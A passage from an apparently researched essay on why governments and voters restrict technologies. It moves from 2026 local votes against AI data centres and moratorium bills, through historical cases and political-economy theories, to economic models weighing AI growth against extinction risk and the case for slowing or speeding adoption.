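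Most of the reported complaints were local. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasised anger over utility costs and pollution. Residents near proposed sites also commonly worry about water use by cooling systems and noise from fans and generators. In Texas, candidates attacked a sales tax exemption for data centres that could cost the state $3.3 billion. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quoted an organiser who contrasted such subsidies with the closure of rural schools.

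People complain about bills because households can end up paying for infrastructure built for data centres. Suppose a utility has to recover $100 million a year for power lines and generators that it built for a data centre. If the data centre pays $60 million and 500,000 households split the rest equally, each household pays an extra $80 a year. A rule that made the data centre pay the full amount would remove this objection, but it wouldn't satisfy voters who object to AI itself.

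Some voters are concerned about AI itself. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reported that voters raised the economic impact of AI development, alongside energy bills, land use and local control. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. But if only half of voters are concerned about AI, this concern cannot easily explain defeats in almost every town. Either local complaints added many votes or these towns were unusually hostile to AI, which is possible because opponents had often worked to get the question onto the ballot.

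A pollster could separate the two motives by asking opponents whether they would accept a data centre that was silent, recycled its water and paid all its own costs, but the ballots did not include this question. The local motives still seem more likely to have decided most of these votes, because moving a data centre to the next county solves the problem for a voter who fears noise but does almost nothing for one who fears an AI takeover.

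### Wider moratoriums, and what they would do to research

State governments could make it harder to move. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large new data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In Texas, where OpenAI and its partners built their first Stargate data centre, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa during her campaign asked her opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Once in office, she will have to decide whether to impose one herself.

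In March 2026, Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres nationwide until Congress had passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment. A few months earlier, Sanders had released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The bill would thus draw on opposition to data centres, which is popular in many towns, to gain time to deal with the much larger fear of job losses. Congress has not passed it, and like Sanders's later bill on superintelligence, it will lapse in January 2027.

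Local votes against data centres probably do little to slow research. If a developer adds computing power at a steady rate and has to relocate some of it, the average delay is roughly the share it relocates multiplied by the extra time each relocation takes. For example, if votes block a fifth of its planned capacity and each replacement site takes six months longer, the developer reaches any given total about 1.2 months late. If votes block a twentieth, the delay is about nine days.

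Even this may overstate the effect on research. Training is easier to move than other work, because a data centre that trains models can be almost anywhere with enough electricity, while one that runs models for customers works best fairly near them. Developers that run short of chips can also keep their experiments going by using some of the chips that serve customers. But few sites can get a large grid connection quickly. If most of the places with such sites refuse data centres, each move will take longer and the delay could grow from weeks to many months.

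A national moratorium would have a much larger effect, because developers could not avoid it by moving to another state. They could still replace old chips in existing buildings. If each year's chips did 40 per cent more work for the same electricity, a developer that replaced all of its chips every year would increase its computing power by 40 per cent a year. If it had planned to double its computing power every year, it would have about half the planned amount after two years. It could also build abroad, unless export controls on chips prevented it. Although the bill does not restrict research directly, a national limit on computing power would restrict it in practice.

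### Why research is seldom the target

Workers and voters can act more easily against a product or a building than against research. A taxi driver can see a robotaxi taking her passengers, and a householder can find a data centre on a map, but neither can easily tell which experiment will affect them or whether it will work. The farm workers who sued over tomato harvesters could name the university and the crops, and their taxes helped pay for the research. Private companies pay for most AI research, so taxi drivers have no taxpayer's claim on it.

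Local officials also cannot do much more, because a city controls its streets and land use but has no authority over a laboratory in California. Unions usually ask for things an employer can concede, such as notice or pay, whereas a demand to stop all research would leave the employer nothing to offer.

Limits on deployment can still slow research, because a robotaxi company that cannot enter New York earns less and learns less about driving there. Such limits have done Waymo little visible harm so far. It raised $16 billion in the month Hochul dropped her plan, and by June it was preparing to expand to Tokyo and London.

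## What the cases have in common: losers, rulers, officials and rivals

Drivers' unions in New York City and the croppers of Yorkshire both feared for their work. The unions helped to keep Waymo out of the city, but the croppers could not keep shearing frames out of the cloth mills. Workers' fear alone therefore does not predict what a government will do. The cases also differ in who decided, what they restricted, whether the restriction held and what it achieved.

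| Case | Who feared what | Who decided | What they restricted | Did it hold? | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon looms and gig mills, 1551–1809 | Hand workers feared losing work; officials feared riots | Town councils, emperors, Parliament | Deployment, by bans | Partly; machine-made goods came from elsewhere | Protected some incomes for a time |
| Ottoman printing in Arabic script, to 1727 | Scribes feared for their work; sultans perhaps feared for their authority | Sultans, though no edict survives | Deployment, probably by custom | Mostly | Fewer books, partly because few people bought them |
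| Habsburg factories and railways, 1802–1836 | The emperor feared revolution | The emperor | Deployment, mainly new factories in Vienna | About a decade; railways went ahead | Probably a short delay |
| Farm machinery research, 1979–1989 | Farm workers feared losing work | A cabinet secretary and a trial judge | Inputs: public money | The university won on appeal, but funding probably shrank | Perhaps later machines for hand-picked crops |
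| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Biologists feared escaped organisms | Scientists, the NIH, a city council | Research | Yes, until tests eased the fear | Short delays |
| Dangerous viruses, 2014–2017 and from 2025 | Officials feared a pandemic | The White House and the NIH | Inputs: federal grants | For federally funded work | Unknown reduction in risk; some useful work stopped |
| Nuclear weapons design, from 1946 | Officials feared rival states | Congress | Research, by secrecy | Partly | Slowed the spread of weapons, along with controls on materials |
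| Cryptography, 1977–2000 | The NSA feared losing access to foreign messages | The NSA and the State Department | Publication and exports | No | Weaker security in ordinary products |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Officials feared hacking; critics suspected a feud | The Commerce Department | Deployment, by export licence | 18 days | Customers and defenders lost access |
| Bills on superintelligence, 2026 | Sponsors fear an AI takeover | Nobody yet | Research and computing power | Not in force | None yet |
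| Robotaxis, AI layoffs and data centres | Workers fear losing jobs; residents fear bills and noise | Ministers, governors, courts, voters | Deployment and inputs | Locally | Little effect on research so far |

Fears about jobs mostly led to limits on deployment or public funding. Governments restricted research itself mainly when they feared an accident or a foreign enemy. Economists and political scientists have four main explanations for why governments block technology, and each fits some cases better than others.

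### Workers with a lot to lose

Suppose a new machine saves 10 million buyers $10 each and costs 5,000 workers $10,000 each. The buyers gain $100 million and the workers lose $50 million, so the country is better off. But each worker has a thousand times as much at stake as each buyer. A worker will give up a day's pay to attend a hearing, while the hour a buyer spends writing to a legislator may be worth more than the $10 saved. If each worker gives $500, they raise $2.5 million to campaign against the machine. The buyers could match this with 25 cents each, but collecting it from 10 million people would probably cost more than it raised.

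This explains who campaigned in most of the disputes over jobs. Ribbon weavers, farm workers and taxi drivers organised, but the people who would have bought cheaper ribbons, tomatoes or rides did not. It explains less well who won, because the croppers and the Californian farm workers had plenty at stake and still lost. The example also leaves out the machine's owner. A manufacturer that keeps $30 million of the gain has far more at stake than any worker and can pay for its own campaign. Workers did best when they already had legal powers, as guild masters did, or when the other side put up little resistance, as in India and New York.

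*Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) models how voters in a democracy could choose to stop their economy from growing. In the model, everyone works for three periods. People who spend the first two learning one technology can become managers of it in the third, and managers earn more when they can hire plenty of young workers. A newer technology draws some of the young away, so managers and the middle-aged people training to replace them tend to vote to ban it. The young vote against a ban because they have nothing invested in the old technology. Older unskilled workers also tend to oppose a ban, because young people studying the new technology don't compete with them for work.

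The three age groups are equally large, so if all the young oppose a ban, it passes only when more than three-quarters of everyone else supports it. If two economies differ only in how many people had specialised in old technologies at the start, one can end up growing forever and the other not growing at all. In *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996), the same economists instead found a long cycle in which people who succeeded with one innovation use their political influence to prohibit the next, and innovation resumes only as they leave the economy.

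The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire fit this idea well, since the machine they relied on had once threatened hand-knitters. But the model assumes that supporters of a new technology cannot pay its opponents to accept it. Krusell and Ríos-Rull acknowledged in 1992 that allowing such payments might fundamentally change the results. Majority votes also decided few of the real cases. Small groups more often pressured officials, as they do in a model by Bridgman, Livshits and MacGee (2004). In that model, skilled workers lobby for bans on better technology and win more protection when productivity growth slows.

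The best statistical evidence comes from Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*. They reasoned that producers of an old technology will lobby against a new one only if it is such a close substitute that obstructing it would let them keep their customers. A canal company might lobby against a railway, but a country without navigable rivers has no canal companies. If lobbying slows adoption, technologies with a close predecessor should spread especially slowly in countries where lobbying is easy.

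Comin and Hobijn's data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over 215 years fit this prediction. The delay was greater under military or less democratic governments, and where courts were weak. General poverty cannot easily explain the pattern, because it would presumably slow technologies without a predecessor too. However, Comin and Hobijn did not measure lobbying directly, and their list contains only major technologies, so it would miss any that lobbyists stopped completely.

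### Rulers who could lose power

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) doubted that economic losers explain much about why technologies are blocked. They pointed out that groups such as the Luddites usually failed. They also asked why a group strong enough to block a technology would not allow it and tax the gains. They answered that the new technology might remove the group from power, leaving it unable to tax anyone.

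In their model, the ruler also owns the business that the new technology would replace. Let *T* be what holding power is worth to him, *Π* the profit of the old business, and *G* the tax he could collect from the new one if he stayed in power. He keeps power with probability *q* if he blocks the technology and *s* if he allows it, and blocking costs him *C*. Blocking is worth *qT* + *Π* − *C*, because he keeps the business even if he loses power. Allowing is worth *s*(*T* + *G*). He therefore blocks when

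(*q* − *s*)*T* + *Π* > *sG* + *C*.

The first term is his expected loss of future power, and *sG* is his expected share of the gains. Suppose *T* is 100, *Π* is 20, *G* is 40, *C* is 5 and *q* is 0.9. If the technology doesn't threaten his position, *s* is also 0.9. The left side is then 20 and the right side is 41, so he allows the technology even though it ruins his business. If the technology cuts his chance of staying in power, *s*, to 0.5, the left side rises to 60 and the right side falls to 25, so he blocks it.

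The argument about taxes is less convincing for people who have little power. A guild could stop a loom in its own town but could not tax cheap ribbon across Germany, and the Californian farm workers could not make Congress compensate them. Economic losers may therefore block a technology because blocking is the only power they have.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, extended the theory to explain which rulers are most likely to block. A technology multiplies output by *α*. The ruler's advantage over challengers is *μ* if he allows it and *γμ* if he blocks it, where *γ* is above 1 because change unsettles politics. Citizens keep a ruler who allows the technology with probability ½ + *μ*. They keep one who blocks it with probability ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1), where the last term reflects their wish to replace him and get the gains. As long as both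 probabilities are between 0 and 1, he blocks when

*γ* > *α* + 3(*α* − 1)/(2*μ*).

For example, suppose the technology raises output by 10 per cent (*α* = 1.1) and *γ* is 3. The ruler multiplies his chance of keeping power by output for each choice and compares the results.

| Ruler's position | Keeps power if he allows | Keeps power if he blocks | Value of allowing | Value of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
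| Weak (*μ* = 0) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Middling (*μ* = 0.2) | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Entrenched (*μ* = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The weak ruler has no advantage to protect, and his subjects are more likely to remove him if he denies them the gains from new technology. The entrenched ruler is safe either way, so he allows the technology and takes the extra revenue. Only the ruler in the middle has power that he might lose by allowing the technology and can keep by blocking it. Blocking is also more attractive when holding office brings large rents that do not depend on the technology, such as income from feudal estates.

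Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why Britain and Germany industrialised before Russia and Austria-Hungary. In 1850 Germany had 5,856 kilometres of railway, while the Habsburg empire, with a similar population, had 1,357 and Russia only 501. In their view, British and German landowners felt secure, while the Russian and Habsburg elites did not.

Acemoglu and Robinson called these interpretations speculative, and that caution is justified for Austria. The Austrian government had approved a steam railway in 1836, so the country's short network is weak evidence that the government was still blocking railways in 1850. It is also hard to measure how secure a ruler felt. A historian who already knows that Germany industrialised may be too ready to describe its landowners as secure. Acemoglu and Robinson cite evidence that Prussian landowners opposed industry in the east and distrusted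 railways before mid-century.

Among the recent cases, China fits the theory best. Its leaders promote AI but tell companies to manage how fast it replaces workers, which should bring most of the gains with less risk of unrest. Rulers often have such a choice between versions of a technology. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) connected his work on institutions to his research on innovation by describing how the choice of technology affects the distribution of resources.

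### Officials and visible mistakes

Officials will probably hear from the victims of a harmful product they approve, but usually not from the people a useful product they reject would have helped, because those people rarely find out. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the US Food and Drug Administration, applies this to new medicines. Faster approval that saved 3,000 patients and caused 300 more deaths from bad drugs would benefit the country, but officials would face 300 grieving families and few grateful ones.

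The page quotes Henry Miller, who led the agency's review of human insulin from recombinant bacteria. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but would not sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The agency approved the insulin about a month later, so the anecdote is better evidence of officials' attitudes than of a long delay. Congress gives officials reason to be cautious about approvals. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes a former head of the agency who could not find one congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug.

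Officials can also approve things too quickly. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard expert on the Food and Drug Administration, traced the agency's flaws to laws that try to balance safety with speed. A 1992 law gave reviewers deadlines, which can push them to approve a drug before they have resolved their doubts.

Which mistakes officials avoid depends on who can complain about them. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled a regulator who sets an electricity company's prices without knowing its costs. The company protests if the regulator is too strict but keeps quiet if the regulator is too generous. Less able regulators tend to be generous so that the company won't expose their mistakes. The same wish to avoid criticism can make a drug regulator too strict and a price regulator too lenient.

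Blame avoidance explains the biological cases fairly well. Officials suspended tuberculosis research that was unlikely to cause a pandemic, and few patients will ever know whether the research would have helped them. But blame avoidance does not explain why the NIH sent so few risky projects to its review panel before 2021, or why the Trump administration imposed no new controls after the break-ins of July 2026. The NIH was funding the projects itself, and a president who has promised to win an AI race can expect criticism for slowing AI development.

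Officials also find it easier to delay a new AI model than to withdraw one, because they get less blame for a delay. Fable's customers complained as soon as they lost access in June 2026. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, most people had never used it and could not say what they were missing. Officials who want to avoid complaints therefore have reason to prefer reviews before release.

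### Rivals abroad

Blocking a technology is riskier for a ruler when another state may adopt it first. The middling ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model blocks because blocking is worth 1.00 to him and allowing only 0.77. If blocking also carried a 30 per cent chance of conquest, it would be worth 0.70, and he would allow the technology if doing so removed that danger. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Russia, whose rulers accepted industry after losing the Crimean War, and Japan, whose elites modernised under pressure from Western powers. Parliament's support for textile machines during the war with France also fits this pattern, as does the competition between guild towns that Desmet, Greif and Parente modelled.

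Officials can also use rivalry in one technology as a reason to accept more risk from another. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* that officials are using an AI race with China to justify looser nuclear safety rules, because data centres need electricity. Its report *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes efforts to shorten construction times by relaxing long-established methods of risk analysis and limits on acceptable risk. The institute opposes nuclear expansion, and some of the old rules may have been too strict.

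Rivalry also gives governments a reason to impose restrictions. The United States made bomb designs secret and controlled encryption exports because it had foreign enemies. A state in a technological race therefore tends to let its own researchers continue while limiting what foreigners can learn or buy. The June order on Anthropic's models took this form, although it cut off Americans too.

Governments sometimes give up a powerful weapon even when they have a rival. Sweden pursued nuclear weapons from the 1940s and could have built them by the late 1950s, but had abandoned the programme by 1968. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, attributes this to the weapons' limited value as a deterrent, their cost and growing public opposition. A small arsenal might have drawn Sweden into a war, so restraint arguably made the country safer. A government that thinks the first country to build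 superintelligence will dominate the world would find restraint much harder to accept.

### Do leading firms want the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to make the rules serve its interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Critics of AI regulation, including Marc Andreessen, accuse the leading AI developers of seeking it for this reason. A licence that costs $20 million to obtain is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but a start-up with $15 million in the bank could not afford it.

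Established firms have used rules against rivals before. The American textile code of 1933 protected existing mills, and Uber's support for New York's drivers helped keep Waymo out. In AI, the largest companies have agreed to write common safety standards, and smaller laboratories have complained that officials would not show them the review framework.

But restrictions have often hurt leading firms. Software companies fought the encryption controls, large growers opposed the limits on farm research, and the June order took away the newest product of a leading AI developer. Leaver's study also found that American state commissions with longer terms reviewed electricity prices more often when costs fell, and that each extra year of term was associated with a saving of about $20 a year for the average household. This is evidence against the simplest version of capture, in which companies buy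 favours, because regulators with longer terms would then be cheaper to influence and should review prices less often when costs fall.

Rules can also favour large firms without anyone intending it. In Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, an honest regulator has to judge a product from the maker's own tests. When testing periods are short, the regulator wrongly rejects more good products from small firms, for which testing is expensive, and wrongly approves more bad ones from large firms. The pattern reverses when testing periods are long. So if small AI developers did badly under a licensing system, that would not prove that the large ones had captured it.

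A better test is whether a company supports rules that would cost it more than they would cost its competitors. By this test, the charter in the Sanders–Casar bill deserves more suspicion than the computing cap in SB 27. But the motives of a rule's supporters don't show whether the rule reduces the danger.

### Technologies that nobody built

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that useful general technologies always spread eventually. One of his examples is the Ottoman Empire's delay in adopting printing, although the sultans may never have issued a ban. Harrison replies that even a temporary delay can be valuable, and that AI's drivers differ from those of older general technologies. Individual tinkerers developed many of the older technologies, while a few very large companies build frontier AI.

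*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists many examples of restraint. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft and radiological weapons, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. English builders avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

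Most of these governments were cancelling their own projects, often because of cost or internal quarrels, and did not have to stop private companies. Maas identifies several conditions that made restraint easier: a long and uncertain path to success, no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He considers these conditions weak or absent for AI. He is probably right about the most important one, the lack of profitable products, since frontier developers already sell such products at each stage.

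The research group AI Impacts examined three technologies that people declined to use despite large benefits. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) on nuclear power estimates that some countries accept net losses of up to tens of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of lives a year to avoid it. A companion study of the same title (2023) estimates that geoengineering to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere would have a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and a global benefit roughly a thousand times as large by mid-century. The third study covers trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines.

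In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), Rick Korzekwa concluded that social norms can stop valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. But norms can change quickly. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo on geoengineering with a paper in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Korzekwa's greatest doubt was whether anyone had really been tempted. The temptation is much clearer in AI than in geoengineering, where no company could collect most of the trillions of dollars in benefits because a cooler planet benefits everybody.

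Of the three, nuclear power comes closest to being an expensive commercial technology, but people disagree about how much regulation held it back. Korzekwa blames safety oversight for a tenfold rise in American construction costs and argues that building fewer plants also slowed learning. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that licensing a new reactor costs $50 million to $100 million in fees and takes six years on average. The fees are at most 1 per cent of the cost of a $10 billion project, so any large effect of regulation would have to come mostly from delays and design changes.

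AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that costs fell elsewhere. South Korea cut construction costs by about 40 per cent between its first and latest reactors, and China's fell from around $5,180 per kilowatt to $1,300, partly because domestic parts replaced imports. Rising costs are not inevitable, then, but safety rules may not be their main cause. The Cato Institute (2025), a think tank that usually favours less regulation, notes that the American and British governments launched reactor programmes on promised costs far below what builders were then achieving, so the industry's own optimism may explain part of its failure.

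Drawing lessons from well-known cases is risky because people are more likely to remember some outcomes than others. Suppose governments try to stop 100 technologies and succeed with 60. If historians later write about 10 per cent of the successes and 80 per cent of the failures, readers will learn of six successes and 32 failures, and conclude that suppression works about 16 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent. Maas argues that people do remember the failures more than the successes, because a weapon that was never built receives little attention or seems in hindsight never to have been possible.

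Looking for successful restraint creates the opposite bias. AI Impacts chose technologies that people had resisted, so its studies are good evidence that restraint can last for decades but not that it usually does. Harrison looked for cases involving protests and estimated, for example, that protests raised the chance of Europe's late-1990s halt on genetically modified crops by 30 to 50 percentage points. His estimates are rough guesses based on a few hours' work on each case, and he had taken part in AI protests himself.

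Memory also distorts judgments about whether suppression was wise. People can see that printing was useful because it eventually spread, but nobody can point to a disaster that a government prevented by stopping a technology. An unbiased study would start with a list of feared technologies, including ones that governments left alone, drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. Nobody appears to have done such a study on a large scale.

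### When everyone would lose

The theories of economic and political losers assume that a new technology benefits some people at the expense of others. This fits the fear of job loss, but an AI takeover would harm everyone, including the developers and their investors, so there would be no winners to compensate the losers. People mainly dispute how likely a takeover is, rather than who should bear the loss. No small group has a special reason to organise against it, and each person can leave the campaigning to others.

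A ruler who expected an AI takeover should be very willing to block AI if blocking would improve his chance of keeping power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's condition, his chance of keeping power if he allows AI, *s*, would be close to zero, so no amount of tax revenue could persuade him to allow it. But if he thinks a rival country will build the same system anyway, his chance if he blocks it, *q*, is close to zero too, and he gains little by stopping his own developers. A leader can therefore take the danger seriously and still oppose a pause that binds only one country. Developers can reason the same way about their competitors. A leader who expects to control the technology may even think it will strengthen his position, in which case *s* is higher than *q*.

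Fear of blame would not motivate officials in the usual way either, because nobody would hold hearings after an AI takeover. Officials can expect blame only for smaller accidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and measures that prevent those might not prevent a takeover.

Partial success would also help less than it did with earlier technologies. Korzekwa points out that most past risks grew with the amount of a technology in use, so a country that built half as many nuclear plants had roughly half as much waste. If a single AI system could take over, a government that stopped 19 of 20 dangerous projects could still fail because of the last one.

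## When slowing a technology is worth its cost: the economic models

A government that blocks a technology to protect its own power, or to avoid blame, may still be right to slow it down. To judge when slowing is worthwhile, economists usually imagine a government that cares only about its people's welfare and can enforce whatever it decides. They weigh what the technology adds to income against what it might destroy to work out how fast people should adopt it.

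### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that an economics journal published the following year, supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a share *g* but carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. An American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones values a year of life at around $250,000, so *v* is about 6.

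As people get richer, *v* rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How quickly it rises depends on *γ*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if *γ* is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3. Jones assumes that AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American rate. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, people should stop when *v* reaches 10.

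| *γ* | *v*, if consumption is *c* times today's | Years of AI use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 7*c* − 1 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, *δv* is 12 per cent from the start, and people should not use AI at all, whatever the value of *γ*.

Jones also considers a one-time risk that people take when they adopt the technology. With *γ* at 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in return for growth of 10 per cent a year. Even for infinite consumption they should accept only 7.1 per cent, because there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make them. But if AI also halved the ordinary death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5, the acceptable risk with 10 per cent growth would rise to 29 per cent. The figure is higher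 because people would be trading one risk of dying for another, and longer life does not lose its value as extra consumption does.

If *γ* is 1 or less, the model strangely implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to prefer the rows of the table with *γ* above 1. Even those rows may allow too much risk, because the model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people think the chance of extinction is much worse.

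### Changing the risk until the answer reverses

Take a 40-year-old who consumes $40,000 a year and expects to live another 40 years. AI would raise her consumption by 10 per cent for life, which is $4,000 a year, or $160,000 in total. With *v* at 6, each year of her life is worth $240,000, and all 40 are worth $9.6 million. (Discounting the future would shrink both totals in the same proportion.)

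| Risk that AI kills her | Expected loss | Gain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $48,000 | $160,000 | Use AI |
| 1% | $96,000 | $160,000 | Use AI |
| 1.67% | $160,000 | $160,000 | Either |
| 2% | $192,000 | $160,000 | Do without it |

The answer reverses at *g*/*v*, or about 1.67 per cent. If AI raised her consumption by only 5 per cent, it would reverse at 0.83 per cent.

The table compares using AI now with never using it, but she could also wait. A year's delay costs her $4,000. If safety research during that year cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent, it would save her 0.05 per cent of $9.6 million, or $4,800. She should therefore wait, even though at a 1 per cent risk she would rather have AI now than never. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about one in 2,400, while a permanent ban is worthwhile only if the risk stays above about one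 in 60. Jones leaves safety research out of his calculations but notes that it could make delay the best choice.

### Waiting to learn about harms

Most harms from AI would fall short of extinction. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove harmful, for instance because people use it for disinformation or cyberattacks. If it does, some industries will be unable to return to the old technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so waiting provides information.

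Let *O* be an industry's yearly output with the old technology and *N* its output with the new one. A disaster would do damage worth *d* times *N* every year. The industry should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is this year's gain. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly chance of the disaster if it is, and *η* is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The bracket is the present value of everything the industry would lose by being stuck, where *ρ* is the discount rate and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of the two technologies.

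Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance that the new technology is dangerous, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is, and an even chance that an industry using it could not switch back afterwards. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. In one case, the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and a disaster would do damage worth three times the industry's output. After 20 years, switching would gain 13 per cent of the old technology's output, but the expected loss is 44 per cent, so the industry should wait. After 36 years without a disaster, the gain is 24 per cent and the expected loss 23 per cent, so it should switch. The most dangerous industries switch last, after about 40 years.

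If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because the damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a yearly loss that starts at $1 is worth $71 today if it grows by 2.6 per cent, and $500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. This effect of growth is the weakest part of the result, since it depends on damage that grows forever at nearly the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the two losses would be worth only $42 and $83. If the damage is smaller than the industry's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

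Without regulation, companies would adopt a new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the expected damage they ignore would correct this. If a disaster would cost society three times the industry's output but cost the company only two times that output, the tax starts at about 36 per cent of output and shrinks as the years pass without a disaster. One tax rate for every industry may not work, because a social media company, for example, might profit from disinformation that harms everyone else and so adopt first when it should adopt last. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting low-risk industries adopt freely while the most dangerous ones wait until a set date.

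They assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning by doing as well as learning by waiting. Their regulator sets a maximum scale for the technology in each period and revises it as evidence arrives. If *ℓ*ₜ is the scale in period *t*, which can rise but never fall, the regulator plans the path that maximises

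E[Σ *β*^(*t*−1) *V*(*μ*ₜ, *ℓ*ₜ)],

where *V* is the benefit to society given current beliefs *μ*ₜ about whether the technology is good, and *β* discounts later periods. This path becomes the cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not estimate any numbers, but a small example illustrates the logic. In it, a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being good, and units cannot be removed once built. Each unit brings a benefit of 1 a year if the technology is good and does harm of 3 a year if it is not. Building ten units now has an expected benefit of 2 a year, or 4 over two years. If everyone will know the truth after a year anyway, building nothing until then is better, with an expected benefit of 8. If people can learn only by trying, building one unit first gives 7.6. A company that bears a third of the harm expects 12 from building all ten units now and 8 from waiting, so it will not wait unless a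 cap forces it to.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company knows or how much harm it ignores. In their model, the company is always more willing to take risks than society, so if it chooses to go slower than the cap, society benefits too. The regulator therefore never has to make it go faster. The cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

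Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap can apply to development as well as deployment, so their model comes closest of these to supporting a limit on research. California's SB 27 would set similar caps, which officials would adjust every quarter. But in June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The break-ins disclosed the following month weaken the first reason but support the second, since the companies learned how their models would behave by running them.

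### When going faster is safer

In Jones's model, a world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start instead from a world that already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. Every year that people spend at a dangerous level of technology adds to the total risk, so moving on quickly may be safer. Total risk is

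*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*)/*Ȧ* d*A*,

and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−*X*). Here *A* is the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) is the yearly risk at that level, and *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances. For example, if a dangerous period carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and lasts 200 years, *X* is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82 per cent. At twice the speed, the period lasts 100 years and the chance is 90 per cent.

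This helps only if the danger eventually passes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it could, because people give up a larger share of their income for safety as they get richer. In their simulation, the yearly risk is now about 0.1 per cent and starts falling in roughly 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is 65 per cent. Leaping ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, but a risk of little more than 1 per cent from the leap itself would cancel the gain.

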